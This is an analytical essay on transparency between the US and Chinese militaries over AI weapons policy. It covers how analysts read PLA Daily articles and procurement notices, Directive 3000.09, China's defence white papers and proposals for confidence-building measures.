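Publishing a policy exposes much less than admitting inspectors does, but it also reassures a rival much less. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore better explains why the PLA would refuse to let Americans examine its software than why the PLA has not published even a summary of its approval procedure.

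### When a rival assumes the worst

Gregory Allen, who wanted the Pentagon and the PLA to talk directly, argued in the CSIS commentary that Chinese secrecy was itself "a source of risk". He wrote in 2022 that the United States knew very little about how thoroughly the PLA tested its AI or about its procedures for preventing accidents. Planners who lack this information may prepare for a careless opponent. Wu, who is much more sympathetic to Beijing's reasons for secrecy, also values the unofficial nuclear talks because they help both sides avoid worst-case assumptions.

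Iraq is the clearest example of the danger. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors looking for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons programmes, but Iraq had suspended them by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The most contested sites included the presidential palaces where he lived and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him.

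Saddam's obstruction of inspectors was weak evidence of weapons, because a ruler who feared a coup would also have kept them out of the palace. Still, the US had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman believe that both sides could have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not threatened the regime. This is hard to test, but the case shows how a government can suffer for keeping secrets, even when its reasons are unrelated to what its rival suspects.

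Silence can do harm even when a rival interprets it correctly. Suppose an American planner would rush an untested weapon into service if they believed the chance that the PLA was careless was above 40%. After allowing for the PLA's secretive habits, the planner still puts the chance at 51% and rushes the weapon. The PLA's silence barely changed this estimate, but a published policy would have lowered it to 33%, and the planner would have kept testing.

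### An accident under unseen rules

Suppose a Chinese drone shoots down an American patrol plane over the South China Sea and kills the crew. Within an hour, Beijing calls Washington to say that the drone had lost contact with its operator and that its software mistook the plane for an attacker. The president's advisers, who have never seen the rules under which the drone operates, have to decide whether to believe this or treat the shooting as the start of a planned attack.

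A mistake can end restraint on both sides. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount how German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by accident. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Britain and Germany were already at war, so Washington and Beijing would have more reason to stop and ask questions.

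The telephone call helps only a little. Suppose the advisers at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect Beijing to claim an accident after 90% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks. The call then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 53%.

Now suppose that the PLA had published a rule years earlier requiring units to recall every aircraft of the same type after an unintended attack. American radar operators see the other aircraft turn back and land. Suppose the PLA would do this after 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would want its aircraft in the air. The estimated probability of an accident then rises to 82%. Without the published rule, the operators might interpret the same movements as regrouping for a second strike.

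The date of the rule matters because if Beijing produced it only after the shooting, it could have written the rule to suit its story. Players in the Track 2 game in Thailand came to a similar view.

Some published rules would make things worse. If the PLA had announced only that a human approves every attack, the advisers might conclude that a human had approved this one. A promise of human control is reassuring in peacetime, but after an accident the advisers would learn more from a rule for what the unit must do when the system fails. China's public statements on military AI contain many promises of control but no procedure for handling such failures.

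The PLA might not have to publish the recall rule. Its officers could explain it to American officers at the regular meetings on maritime safety, which would keep it out of the newspapers. But then someone in Washington who had attended the meeting would have to reach the president's advisers before they decided how to respond.

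## How each side reads the other's military writings

The PLA publishes almost no rules for its use of AI, but its officers, teachers and engineers often write about the subject, and American analysts search their work for clues. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, drew on more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Party control of the army. The main difficulty for analysts is working out whose view each article represents.

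### What analysts use instead of a policy

Orders from the Central Military Commission would settle most questions about PLA policy, but the Commission releases few of them. Analysts therefore rely on weaker sources, which the table ranks by authority.

| Source | Who is behind it | Authority on policy | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, white papers and the few regulations made public | The leadership | Highest | Aims and priorities |
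| Academy textbooks | PLA universities and academies | High, though a textbook is not an order | What officers learn about future war |
| PLA Daily | The Central Military Commission | High for commentaries in the paper's own name, lower for signed essays | Approved positions and permitted debates |
| Journal articles | Individual researchers | Low | Technical problems and new ideas |
| Procurement notices | The unit or institute that is buying | None directly | What the PLA wants to acquire |
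| Exercises and parades | The units taking part | None directly | What units can do, or want foreigners to see |

Even a published textbook can leave a military's doctrine open to dispute. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) treats the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, as a decisive turn in doctrine towards AI. But *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021), published a year after the textbook, says the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of "intelligentization", let alone a formal plan. Both could be right, since a university can teach an idea before the Central Military Commission decides what units must do about it.

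The sources at the bottom of the table have little authority but can be better evidence of what the PLA is doing. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was trying to attract companies that had not worked for it before, so it had good reason to describe accurately what it wanted. However, the requests were all unclassified, mostly involved small budgets and short deadlines, and included no major weapons. They also don't show whether the things the PLA wanted to try worked.

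Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. PLA authors had many ideas for using AI to speed up decisions and coordinate groups of machines, but the researchers found no evidence in PLA publications that units were doing either.

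### Telling an official line from an opinion

The PLA Daily publishes nothing without official permission, but permission to print an essay is not an endorsement. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) describes a debate between two writers, Liang and Hong, that the newspaper published in March 2021. Liang expected uncrewed systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting. Hong replied that humans must keep control of the "right to fire". They could not both have been stating PLA policy, and the newspaper left the question open.

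An analyst can look for several signs that an article expresses more than its author's opinion:

- The paper publishes it as an editorial or under its own name.
- Many authors repeat the same wording over several years.
- The paper stops printing the opposite view.
- The wording appears in a regulation, a textbook or a speech by Xi.
- The PLA spends money or changes its training to match.

Journalists often skip these checks. On New Year's Eve 2024, the PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI must remain a tool under human judgment. Within days, the headline of The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) attributed this view to the whole armed forces. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) similarly reported what the PLA "preferred".

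One article was not enough to support the headlines, though they may have been right. Lim's count of PLA Daily articles is much better evidence. Articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing this message grew only from about 5% to 6%. The newspaper has repeated the message steadily for years.

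Lim concludes that the PLA as an institution is publicly committed to this position, but makes no claim about what officers privately believe. The count relies on keywords, so it may miss articles that make the same point in other words.

Probasco and colleagues concluded from the procurement notices that the PLA wants AI systems that advise commanders partly because it thinks its officers are weak. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for letting AI substitute for commanders, even though Xi has removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. The two findings are compatible if an inexperienced commander relies on the software's advice and still signs the order. This would satisfy the newspaper's rule while producing the kind of empty human approval that Sun Chenghao of CISS has criticised.

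### Two studies of PLA authors

CNA, a research organisation near Washington that works for the US military, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from six outlets for *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021). Its researchers coded the articles' contents to compare the authors' views. Most authors wanted or expected humans to stay in control of combat, while a minority foresaw a much smaller human role, and the researchers found no consensus. The researchers warned that the articles might not reflect official policy.

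About 36 of the 52 articles came from the PLA Daily, so the survey mostly shows which opinions one newspaper would print. Still, if the PLA had settled the question by 2021, its own newspaper would probably not have published both answers.

Metcalf looked for the PLA's views on the ethics of military AI and found no public official policy, so the study relied on close reading of a handful of fairly authoritative sources. In one of these, a 2019 article, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science worried about who would be responsible if an AI weapon destroyed a civilian target. They also raised the possibility of a superintelligent machine enslaving humanity.

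Metcalf's most useful finding is that a PLA researcher who thinks the army should worry about accountability will avoid recommending a policy, because setting policy is the Party's job. The researcher will instead summarise Western scholars who share the worry. In one PLA-funded article on autonomous weapons, scientists at the National University of Defense Technology cited only foreign publications, then argued that the best weapon system at present combines humans and machines.

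This style makes the articles hard to interpret. An author who summarises an American debate may share the Americans' concern, be looking for a weakness to exploit, or just be reviewing the literature. The defence university article is easier to interpret because it includes a conclusion of its own.

Metcalf also links the PLA's interest in human control to the Party's demand for absolute control over the army. The link is plausible, but none of the sources mentioned the Party when discussing AI ethics. Metcalf suggests that the writers may have taken the Party's role for granted, but if mentioning the Party and omitting it both support the theory, these sources cannot be used to test it. Lim found that PLA Daily authors defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control, but noted that an operational argument can also serve a political purpose.

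### Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons

Chinese authors openly discuss the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons but rarely discuss China's own systems. Beijing has released little official information about how it commands its nuclear forces, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a February 2026 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

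*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) surveys the Chinese literature. Chinese analysts warn that AI could give leaders less time to decide, mislead them with poor data, or produce advice that nobody can explain. They have little trust in AI in nuclear command and want humans to remain central. They also fear that American AI could help find China's missile launchers.

It can be hard to tell which country a Chinese author is describing. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes a Chinese passage listing three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons, including more autonomous missile launchers. Su and Yuan present the passage as part of Chinese research on the potential of such systems, and think this research matches the priorities in a Chinese white paper. Yuan's 2026 survey gives nearly the same list, but as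 developments that Chinese analysts are watching in other nuclear powers. An American official would draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

Wang and colleagues found that the articles they reviewed by PLA authors, from January 2024 to July 2025, paid little attention to escalation, loss of control over AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The researchers suggested that PLA authors may not be interested in these dangers, may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

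The choice of journals may also explain part of the gap. The 16 on the list include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, whose authors have little reason to discuss how a war might escalate. The researchers also searched the PLA Daily, but only for those 19 months. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, studied about 370 military theory articles that the newspaper published in 2023 and found that authors acknowledged the risks of unintended escalation and loss of human control. PLA authors are aware of these dangers, though they write much more about finding and hitting targets.

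### An article about supervised command

Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022), in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, summarised a PLA Daily article called "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems". A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for a person to approve each attack, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself unless a human supervisor steps in. The article argued that technology would push armed forces towards putting humans on the loop, and that keeping them in the loop was only an intermediate stage.

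An American reader could interpret this in three ways.

| Reading | What the author means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Armed forces everywhere are moving this way | The author relies on foreign examples and asks nothing of the PLA |
| Advocacy | The PLA should move this way | The author recommends it more openly elsewhere, or works for an institute building such systems |
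| Policy | The PLA has decided to move this way | Regulations adopt the wording, opposing articles stop, and units train supervisors |

The author seems to be predicting a change rather than advocating one, since he or she wrote about a "trend" affecting militaries in general. But Metcalf's finding about style makes advocacy hard to rule out, because a PLA author who wanted a change might present it as a trend. The author's other publications would help settle this.

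The evidence for policy is weaker. Lim found that the PLA Daily regularly describes humans in, on and out of the loop as a progression in which commanders delegate limited decisions but can still intervene, so supervision is compatible with the official line on commanders. The procurement notices also include a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and an operator could hardly approve every action. But a single request may have been an experiment. A published training manual for supervisors, or an exercise in which one officer oversees a swarm that picks its own targets, would be much stronger evidence.

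### How Chinese authors read American texts

Chinese military authors often use American publications as a guide to how future wars will be fought. In June 2022, CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* described a PLA Daily article that cited "Mosaic Warfare", a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Chinese author argued that self-organising groups of humans and machines would characterise future warfare.

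Engineers read the Americans the same way. *Analysis of Joint All-Domain Operations and the Applications Within It* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) comes from a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company. It traces an American plan for linking forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere from its origins to live exercises, and ends with lessons about where military technology was heading. *Construction and critical technologies application of distributed intelligent command and control system* (Meng, Fang and Xue, 2024) collects open-source intelligence on similar American projects and identifies the technologies that made them work.

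These authors evidently believed that the Americans meant to build what they described. Kania (2025) found in *Command Confrontation* that the PLA had studied American and Russian concepts closely but looked for approaches suited to China rather than merely copying them. The PLA probably treated the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's 2014 plan to preserve its military lead with technologies such as robotics and autonomy, in the same way.

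Directive 3000.09 limits what the Pentagon may do with such technologies, but there is little evidence of how PLA authors judge it or Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. In the 2021 debate, Hong judged the United States by its conduct, citing civilians killed by American drones as a reason to keep humans in control of firing. The argument was odd, since human operators controlled those drones, but it suggests that a published rule would not have impressed Hong much.

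Chinese nuclear specialists seem less suspicious. Yuan found some agreement among them that no clear sign exists of any nuclear power intending to apply AI or autonomy to the weapons themselves. They may believe the American, British and French promises to keep humans in control, or they may think no government would want to give up that control. Neither example shows that Chinese authors regard American rules as a deception.

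### Mistakes that both sides can make

Analysts sometimes assume that the other country works like their own, an error known as mirror-imaging. An American who is used to independent military journals may think a debate in PLA Daily is open, even though officials have decided which subjects the writers may argue about. A Chinese reader, in turn, may treat an American officer's essay or a DARPA experiment as a decision by the US government.

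Dramatic quotations also attract too much attention. Bassler and Noon quoted one Chinese author who thought *Star Wars* would "become a reality" and another who expected the fantasies of mythology to come true. They warned that such writings were not authoritative, but a politician who repeats the quotations can easily leave that out. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) helps counter that impression by reviewing 59 Chinese journal articles about the technical problems holding back China's military AI. Chinese readers could likewise quote Hegseth's call for an "AI-first" force and ignore the Pentagon's rules on testing.

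China's 2015 defence white paper contained the word *zhinenghua*, which analysts now translate as "intelligentized", but the official English version rendered it as "smart", as Su and Yuan pointed out. Someone who read only the English texts might think the idea first appeared in the 2019 white paper. A Chinese translator could similarly mislead readers by translating the Pentagon's "human judgment" as "human control".

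A large volume of writing can also be mistaken for openness. The PLA Daily published nearly seven articles a day mentioning AI in 2025, yet foreigners still do not know who in the PLA must approve an autonomous weapon. Readers also cannot learn from the Pentagon's many documents whether it has ever rejected one. Short, specific answers to these questions would be more useful than many more speeches.

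### Articles that foreigners cannot read

Foreign researchers have also lost access to some Chinese sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut many foreign institutions off from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wang and colleagues could not get the full text of many journal articles and sometimes had to rely on abstracts, which usually give the main result but may leave out the doubts an analyst most wants to find.

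The procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online. The researchers invited readers to contact them with questions, but they left out references to individual notices because the documents are sensitive. Other analysts therefore cannot easily check whether a quotation is typical or correctly translated.

These restrictions make silence even harder to interpret. If foreign analysts find fewer Chinese articles on AI accidents, PLA authors may have lost interest, editors may have stopped accepting the subject, or the articles may have moved to a database that foreigners cannot access. Chinese analysts can more easily study the Pentagon's main directives, which are online.

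### What a dialogue can correct

Delegates at a Track 2 meeting can ask questions that an analyst reading a document cannot, such as how many seconds a human supervisor "on the loop" has to stop an attack. The answer matters because governments have not agreed on what such phrases mean, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) noted. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries address part of this problem, but a definition does not explain how a particular system works.

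Delegates can also explain which writings matter. A retired PLA officer might tell the Americans that an alarming essay came from a lecturer with no influence, or that a dull one summarised a view shared by senior officers. The Americans could explain that DARPA pays for many ideas that the armed forces never adopt. Wang and colleagues suggested the subjects they found missing, including escalation, as topics for future dialogues. Without revealing the contents, Chinese participants could say whether officers discuss escalation in internal journals.

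Some subjects are probably as difficult to raise in a meeting as in print. The PLA Daily has published about 340 articles connecting AI with the quality of its data, and has also carried complaints about officers who submit false reports. But Lim found no article there on whether officers frightened by Xi's purges might exaggerate their units' readiness and so feed false data to the AI systems that use their reports. Chinese officers may not have noticed the problem, or they may know that they cannot blame Xi's campaign in the Commission's newspaper. A Chinese delegate would take much the same risk by admitting the problem to a room of 40 people, some of whom will report to Beijing.

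## Whether one side should publish when the other does not

The PLA can read the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon has to guess at the PLA's rules from newspaper essays and procurement notices. The case for publishing anyway has four premises:

- A published policy reduces the rival's uncertainty about how the publisher's forces will behave.
- A less uncertain rival does less worst-case planning.
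- These gains do not depend on the rival publishing anything.
- Publication costs little in security.

If all four are true, the United States should publish its policies whether or not China does. If publishing has serious drawbacks, or helps only when both sides do it, the United States might do better to negotiate with China over publication.

### What a Chinese planner would learn

Regular exchanges of doctrine help states tell an accident from an attack, but an essay on Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. AI leaves little such evidence. For example, a drone that passed every test in Directive 3000.09 looks the same in flight as one whose makers skipped those tests.

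In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Thomas Shugart sorted the features of uncrewed ships and aircraft by whether a foreign military can check them. Foreign militaries can observe where a drone goes, how fast it moves, what lights it shows and what it broadcasts, but they cannot readily tell whether a human is steering it or whether it will shoot at a ship that comes too close.

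Publication therefore reduces uncertainty more when the other side can check whether a rule is being followed. Suppose the United States announced that its uncrewed boats would stay at least 500 metres from Chinese warships. A Chinese captain could check this at every encounter and would soon know whether to believe it, but could not check a rule about when the boats open fire. Following a rule in peacetime would also prove little about whether a country would follow it in a war. Shugart expects both countries to abandon their limits on lethal autonomy under the pressure of large-scale combat.

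It is harder to show that a better-informed rival prepares less for the worst case. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned that militaries might skip tests in a race to deploy AI, which the early Brookings-Tsinghua memos were also meant to discourage. Published testing rules should reduce the pressure to rush. A PLA general who believes the Pentagon will spend 18 months testing a new drone has less reason to hurry than one who expects to face it next spring.

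But a policy can also alarm its readers. Readers of Directive 3000.09 learn that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how Americans would respond if their competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even bad ones. Chinese officers can ask the same question about the United States. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* adds that militaries tend to judge one another by worst-case possibilities, and a general who does this may disregard the other side's published rules altogether.

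Publishing a rule could influence even pessimistic planners, because no military can prepare for every danger. Planners have to rank dangers, and a believable rule could lead them to rank one of them lower. This is plausible, but there is no known case of the PLA delaying a weapon because of something the Pentagon published.

### What publication could cost

The main risk arises if publication works as intended and the other side adopts the policies. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a rival could learn from American testing procedures and field more effective weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety measures to seat belts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. RAND thought non-technical subjects, such as risk management and "red lines", were less likely to help Chinese developers, though some still could.

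A more reliable Chinese drone would be more likely to hit American ships in a war over Taiwan, but less likely to start that war by mistake. Horowitz and Scharre left open which effect matters more. CSET recalled that during the Cold War, the United States offered to help others avoid one kind of accident by sharing the coded locks it had developed to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

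Washington can limit what it gives away by publishing its procedures and keeping the results secret. Horowitz and Scharre noted that it already does this with legal reviews: the US military urges other countries to review their weapons strictly, but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. The Pentagon could also announce that every drone must face jamming before it enters service, without disclosing how strong a jammer defeated a particular model. Chinese engineers could think of the test themselves, but they would learn from the result how strong a jammer to build.

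This solution does not work for rules about what a weapon does in battle, because there the procedure itself could help an enemy.

### Proposals for AI confidence-building measures

Several researchers have proposed treating published AI policies as confidence-building measures. They differ in how much they expect from China.

In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Imbrie and Kania proposed measures to correct misperceptions and make policies and capabilities more transparent. They expected only selective cooperation from China and Russia, and acknowledged that work on safety could help those countries field military AI sooner. The CSET article develops similar ideas, starting with common definitions and eventually moving to talks between militaries about testing. It acknowledges that the sharing could be one-sided, and suggests using early exchanges to find out.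 This approach needs some sign of reciprocity fairly soon.

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Cold War measures would probably fail unless governments adapted them to current conditions. Militaries cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it, and dialogue could help them learn sooner. By this reasoning, the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, has a reason to talk whether or not it is grateful for American openness.

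Horowitz and Scharre listed measures for further study without endorsing any of them, and a country could adopt some of them alone. For example, it could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon first. They compared this to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right, which works if those drivers also want to avoid a crash. They also thought that if the United States has its own reasons for keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons, it need not wait to verify anyone else's promise to do the same.

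They were cautiously hopeful about China, partly because Zhou Bo, the PLA senior colonel, had called for AI rules in 2020. They wrote that cooperation might be possible, "especially if the PLA is willing to reciprocate American transparency". The PLA has not reciprocated so far.

Shugart expected more resistance, because Beijing appears to treat military communication links as a reward for American good behaviour and tends to want trust before verification. Western governments usually hope such measures will create trust. Shugart therefore advised Washington to start without China by declaring how its uncrewed ships and aircraft will behave, ideally alongside nine allies and partners, including Japan and the Philippines. Washington would negotiate with China only after that, first on small changes to existing US-Chinese maritime agreements and then on broader ones.

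Moving first helps partly because the country that frames a problem often shapes the norm and can later portray those who reject it as outliers. But Shugart's proposal would let the United States suspend its declaration at any time, and Chinese planners would probably expect it to do so in a crisis, when they would most need to rely on the declaration.

### Allen's objection

Gregory Allen doubted that American openness gives China any reason to reciprocate. In the CSIS commentary, he asked why Beijing should engage seriously in talks when it already had most of what it could gain from them. Washington was publishing a great deal about its efforts to reduce the risks of military AI, and Beijing was earning a reputation for responsibility just by calling for dialogue.

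Allen gave examples of China getting credit for its diplomacy on military AI while avoiding talks about its own practices. In November 2021 the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, ran a headline saying that China's call to regulate military AI showed "global responsibility". In a book, the Oxford AI researcher Michael Wooldridge cited China's diplomacy as an encouraging sign. Meanwhile, the PLA had twice refused to discuss AI with the Pentagon. If its officers had agreed, they would have faced questions about their own tests and safeguards.

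Allen's argument is compatible with the view that a published policy can reassure its readers, but it shows a gap in the claim that the gains do not depend on reciprocity. The Pentagon can reduce China's uncertainty about American AI by publishing its policies even if China publishes nothing, but this does not reduce the Pentagon's own uncertainty about Chinese AI. An American directive also will not make a Chinese early-warning system more reliable.

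Allen disclosed the PLA's refusals so that other countries would know which side would not talk. He did not recommend American secrecy. The disclosure could deprive Beijing of some unearned credit without hiding any American policy.

There is also little reason to think that withholding documents would persuade the PLA to talk. Withholding did not work with the briefing on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, and a policy that thousands of American staff have to follow would be hard to keep from Chinese experts for long.

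China has since joined official AI talks, in 2024 and again in 2026, while Directive 3000.09 remained public, so American openness evidently did not keep Beijing away. But diplomats and economic officials have led those talks, so Allen's point about the PLA still holds. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, noted that the arrangements agreed in September cannot be enforced or verified and would not restrain either country's AI. Beijing could join them without giving up much, as one would expect from Allen's argument.

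The Americans also hope to learn from the talks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think the talks would give Washington insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. A PLA officer could cite the same article as a reason not to take part.

### Reasons to publish that do not concern China

Publishing a policy gives away a bargaining chip only if the government could have kept the policy secret without unacceptable drawbacks. Much of Directive 3000.09 is meant for people who develop and use American weapons. An engineer at a small American drone company may have no security clearance, but needs to know before designing a weapon which tests it must pass. An officer who thinks a superior is rushing a weapon into service can point to a rule that everyone can read.

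Horowitz and Scharre made a similar argument about the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. Officials who worry about safety can cite the principles in disputes within the department. The principles are also aimed at American technology companies, whose engineers may want to know how the military will use their work.

Another reason to publish a review procedure is that members of Congress can then openly debate whether it is strict enough. The Senate's draft defence bill would turn the existing procedure into law. If the procedure were secret, the few members allowed to see it could not explain its faults to voters.

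Allies need to know the rules too. A Japanese captain sailing beside an American drone ship has to know how it will behave, and Japan could hardly join Shugart's declaration without reading it. But the United States could show secret rules to trusted allies and cleared staff, so these reasons do not require it to publish everything. They apply best to general rules that many outsiders have to follow.

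Publication also has a domestic risk. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a government that proclaims principles and visibly breaks them loses credibility and can weaken the principles themselves. But secrecy has domestic drawbacks too. *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders, 2010) observed that Chinese academics had to rely on Western estimates when they discussed their own country's forces. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military contained more detail than any official Chinese document.

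These reasons largely answer Allen's argument, because if the Pentagon would publish its general rules anyway, it loses little when the PLA does not respond. But these reasons do not show that publication reassures China.

### China's defence white papers since 1998

China's defence white papers offer a longer test of whether it responds to calls for openness. In the mid-1990s, the United States and several Asian governments began pressing China to disclose more about its military capabilities, activities and intentions, after it had expanded its position in the South China Sea and used missile tests to intimidate Taiwan. The PLA resisted at first, arguing that transparency helps strong countries at the expense of weak ones.

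China released a white paper on arms control in 1995 and its first on defence in 1998. Asian and Western officials praised both. According to Kiselycznyk and Saunders, this praise and the implied demand for more persuaded China to publish a defence white paper every two years. The Jamestown Foundation (2011) described the series as written mainly for foreigners, to answer their concerns and reduce mistrust.

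To measure what foreigners had gained, Kiselycznyk and Saunders adapted a template by the South Korean defence expert Choi Kang. They divided each white paper into 19 categories, such as doctrine, weapons and budget trends, and gave each category one of four grades. On doctrine, for example, a paper got the lowest grade if it did not discuss the subject, the second if it named the country's doctrine, the third if it described that doctrine, and the highest if it also explained the doctrine's role in defence policy. They graded China's six papers from 1998 to 2008 and recent papers from 13 other Asia-Pacific countries and territories.

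They found a "gradual but modest" increase in transparency. China became more open about its general defence policy, its contacts with foreign militaries and its command structure, but disclosed little about its weapons or force structure. The 2008 paper left out the total number of PLA personnel, which all the earlier papers had mentioned in some way.

Some information appeared only once. For example, the 2002 paper described the air force's structure in detail, but later papers did not, so readers could not tell whether the description was still accurate. Overall, China's 2008 paper was about as open as those of India and most Southeast Asian countries, and much less open than those of Japan and South Korea.

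The method counts only what appears in the white paper, so Australia scored poorly even though it published its defence budgets and other plans separately. It also measures how much a government discloses, not whether the information is true. But a reader can apply the same criteria to each edition, which makes the Chinese trend more reliable than a general impression of openness.

The trend then reversed, at least briefly. *Chinese Military Transparency* (Saunders and Rustici, 2011) gave the 2010 paper a lower rating than previous editions and found that it contained less about China's capabilities. China also abandoned the two-year schedule, publishing the next papers in 2013, 2015 and 2019.

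The record suggests that pressure and praise can get Beijing to publish, though mostly on less sensitive subjects. It is weaker evidence of reciprocity, because the United States already published far more and China began its series of defence white papers after its neighbours had become alarmed. Kardon (2010) offered another explanation in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, arguing that as its forces improved, Beijing began to see openness as a useful tactic for a strong country. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, though, because China's 2010 white paper disclosed less while the PLA was becoming stronger.

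Americans who ask for a Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 are more likely to get a general statement about human control than a list of the officers who approve weapons. They might get further by asking for something narrower, such as a summary of how the PLA reviews whether a weapon is legal, and by giving Beijing credit if it publishes one.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a government to seek reciprocity from a rival. The government announces a small conciliatory step, takes it on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed to respond, and invites the rival to reciprocate in its own way. The step must be easy to see but too small to endanger the country that takes it. The next step can be larger if the rival responds. If the rival exploits the gesture instead, the first government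 resists but remains ready to try again.

Supporters of publishing unilaterally often cite President John F. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. However, the three governments had been negotiating over tests for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them. Kennedy's announcement may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much.

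The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 mainly for its own staff and did not invite a particular Chinese response, so the PLA's silence does not show that Osgood's method fails. For a fairer test, the Pentagon could announce that it will publish a two-page account of how it investigates accidents with autonomous weapons, and invite the PLA to publish something similar within a year. The Pentagon would lose very little if the PLA released nothing, and if the PLA released even a paragraph, the Pentagon could then publish a description of an old accident.

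Beijing might still dismiss published American policies as propaganda. A Chinese response could also take more than a year, since foreign governments pressed China for several years before it issued its first defence white paper. An American administration that wanted quick results might give up too early, or its successor might not want to continue.

### Between publication and secrecy

Washington does not have to choose between publishing a whole policy and hiding it.

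| Course | What it reveals | To whom | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish principles but not procedures | General aims, such as human responsibility | Everyone | A careless military can publish the same principles |
| Exchange documents privately | Procedures, possibly in detail | The rival's officials | One side hands over only vague texts, and outsiders cannot tell |
| Release a document only if the rival releases one | Nothing at first, then similar information from both sides | Everyone | The rival declines, and nobody learns anything |
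| Issue parallel statements | A shared commitment | Everyone | The two governments mean different things by it |
| Brief the rival before release | The new policy and the reasons for it | The rival first, then everyone | The rival declines the briefing, or allies resent hearing later |

Publishing only principles is the safest option but the least informative. China does roughly this in its position papers. If the Pentagon did the same, it would lose the main advantage of its directive, which is that it specifies the responsible officials and the tests they must require.

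A private exchange suits information that would help third countries or embarrass either military if published. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that officers talking privately can ask follow-up questions and feel less pressure to look tough. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams exchanged memos for similar reasons, but the Chinese authors could not speak for the PLA.

The two defence ministries already have a suitable agreement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014). It provides for voluntary briefings on white papers, strategies and other official announcements. Either side can ask to meet a document's main authors, so American officers could ask the people who wrote China's 2025 white paper what its "risk response mechanism" for military AI is. Neither side may tell third parties what it hears without the other's written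 consent. This restriction might encourage the PLA to talk, but it would also stop Washington from passing the answer to Japan.

Publishing only if China does the same makes little sense for rules that the Pentagon needs to publish anyway. It would work better for information that nobody outside the department needs. For example, Washington could offer to disclose how many weapons have gone through its senior review if the PLA discloses how many weapons its lawyers have examined. Neither number would reveal how a weapon works. If the PLA refused, neither side would disclose its number.

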